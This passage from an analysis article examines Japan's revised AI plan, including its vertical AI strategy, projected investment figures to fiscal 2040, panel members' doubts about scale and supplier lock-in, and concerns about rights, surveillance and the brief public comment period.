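Onoda says Japan can compete through vertical AI. In June, she described the government's strategy for it as a way to reproduce the strength of Japan's workplaces with AI. By that strength, she meant the practical skill of people in factories, services and infrastructure, much of which they have never written down. Japan would build AI into that work, create something of its own, then sell it to the world.

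According to the Cabinet Office's slides, developers adapt a general model by adding an industry's data and specialist knowledge, either by training the model further or by letting it look up documents as it works. They then build it into the business's daily work. MUFG Bank and Sakana AI, for example, have developed a system for lending to Japanese companies. It helps with the first analysis of a borrower, runs financial simulations and drafts the documents that bank staff need to approve a loan. Some fairly small specialised models have been more accurate than large commercial ones, according to the slides.

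Building AI with data from Japanese industry could make Japan harder to replace. Tanaka told the panel that AI companies had already collected nearly everything on the public web, while data from Japanese manufacturing and logistics remained unpublished and valuable. If a Japanese company uses such data to build the best AI for shipbuilding or advanced materials, two fields the plan names, foreign customers will have few alternatives.

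But vertical AI makes Japan less dependent only if the general model underneath is secure. If a bank's lending system runs on an American model, an American export order can stop the lending system too. Recording what skilled workers know is also risky, because a rival can copy a data file more easily than an engineer's experience. The plan calls for measures against trade secrets leaking abroad.

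Panel members also raised practical problems. Kitano expected about half of vertical AI to involve physical AI, so success would depend on engineering skills such as sensing and robotics. Yamaguchi warned that closely integrated systems could lock customers in to one supplier, which would recreate inside Japan the dependence that the government wants to avoid abroad. At an earlier meeting in April, Yoshihiro Kawahara, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, said that people who understand both AI and a specific field would be extremely important. Onoda agreed and called training them a particular priority.

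### How much money is there?

On 26 June Onoda cited two figures announced two days earlier. The government expected total investment in strategic fields to exceed 370 trillion yen by fiscal 2040, with more than 100 trillion of that in AI and semiconductors. She said the figures showed high hopes for AI.

Both are projections of public and private money together, so neither is a government budget. The larger one covers 62 products and technologies in 17 fields, among them ships, medicines and games, according to News On Japan's *Takaichi Government Targets 370 Trillion Yen Investment Push*. A footnote to the revised AI plan breaks down the smaller one:

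| Area | Projected investment by fiscal 2040 |
|---|---|
| Vertical AI | 23.1 trillion yen |
| Physical AI | 10.5 trillion yen |
| Semiconductors | 68.0 trillion yen |
| Total | 101.6 trillion yen |

Two-thirds of the money would therefore go to semiconductors, where METI runs the large subsidies. Vertical AI, the part Onoda promoted most, would get less than a quarter.

The government had promised much less of its own money. In December Takaichi committed more than 1 trillion yen to AI measures "for the time being", along with tax breaks for investment. Most of the 100 trillion would have to come from companies or from public funds that the government had not yet promised. Takaichi had also told Onoda to add investment targets to the plan by summer. A projection of combined spending is a weak target, because no one in particular is responsible for meeting it. Okada raised a related question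 about vertical AI in June, asking who would take responsibility for carrying it out.

Kawahara doubted that even these sums were large. In a field such as self-driving cars, he said, a single company may need several trillion yen over ten years, so Japan's budget could do little more than plant seeds. He supported doing so, but wanted the government to check which investments were working before it chose where to invest next.

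A comparison with the United States supports Kawahara. According to the Cabinet Office's slides, private AI investment there reached 285.9 billion dollars in a single year, or about 43 trillion yen at 150 yen to the dollar. Spread evenly over 15 years, Japan's 100 trillion yen comes to less than 7 trillion a year, and most of that is for chips. Japan cannot match American spending in every field, which is a good reason to concentrate on those where it already has unusual data or skills. In her closing remarks, Onoda thanked the members for their advice but did not respond to Kawahara's point.

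### Rights alongside security

Ema objected on different grounds in June. She said that members of the public had written to the government about human rights and the environment, and that the government should give proper attention to rights, democracy and the use of power alongside security. She thought the vertical AI strategy leaned towards economic growth, and that fairness mattered as well as productivity in public services and care. Yamaguchi added that people feared surveillance by the police and the military, so the government had to be clear about what it would use AI for.

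The revised plan promises "due consideration" for human rights and ethics. Onoda acknowledged in June that AI's technical, social and security risks were becoming more serious, but she gave no specific reply on rights or surveillance in her closing remarks.

The government also accepted comments on the draft only from 19 to 23 June. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained that less than a week was too short even for industry to respond properly. The government received about 9,000 comments. Fukuoka suspected that AI bots had written many of them and asked for technical safeguards. Onoda thanked everyone who had commented and said most of the comments were concerned with how to make AI trustworthy. She aimed to finish the plan by early July.
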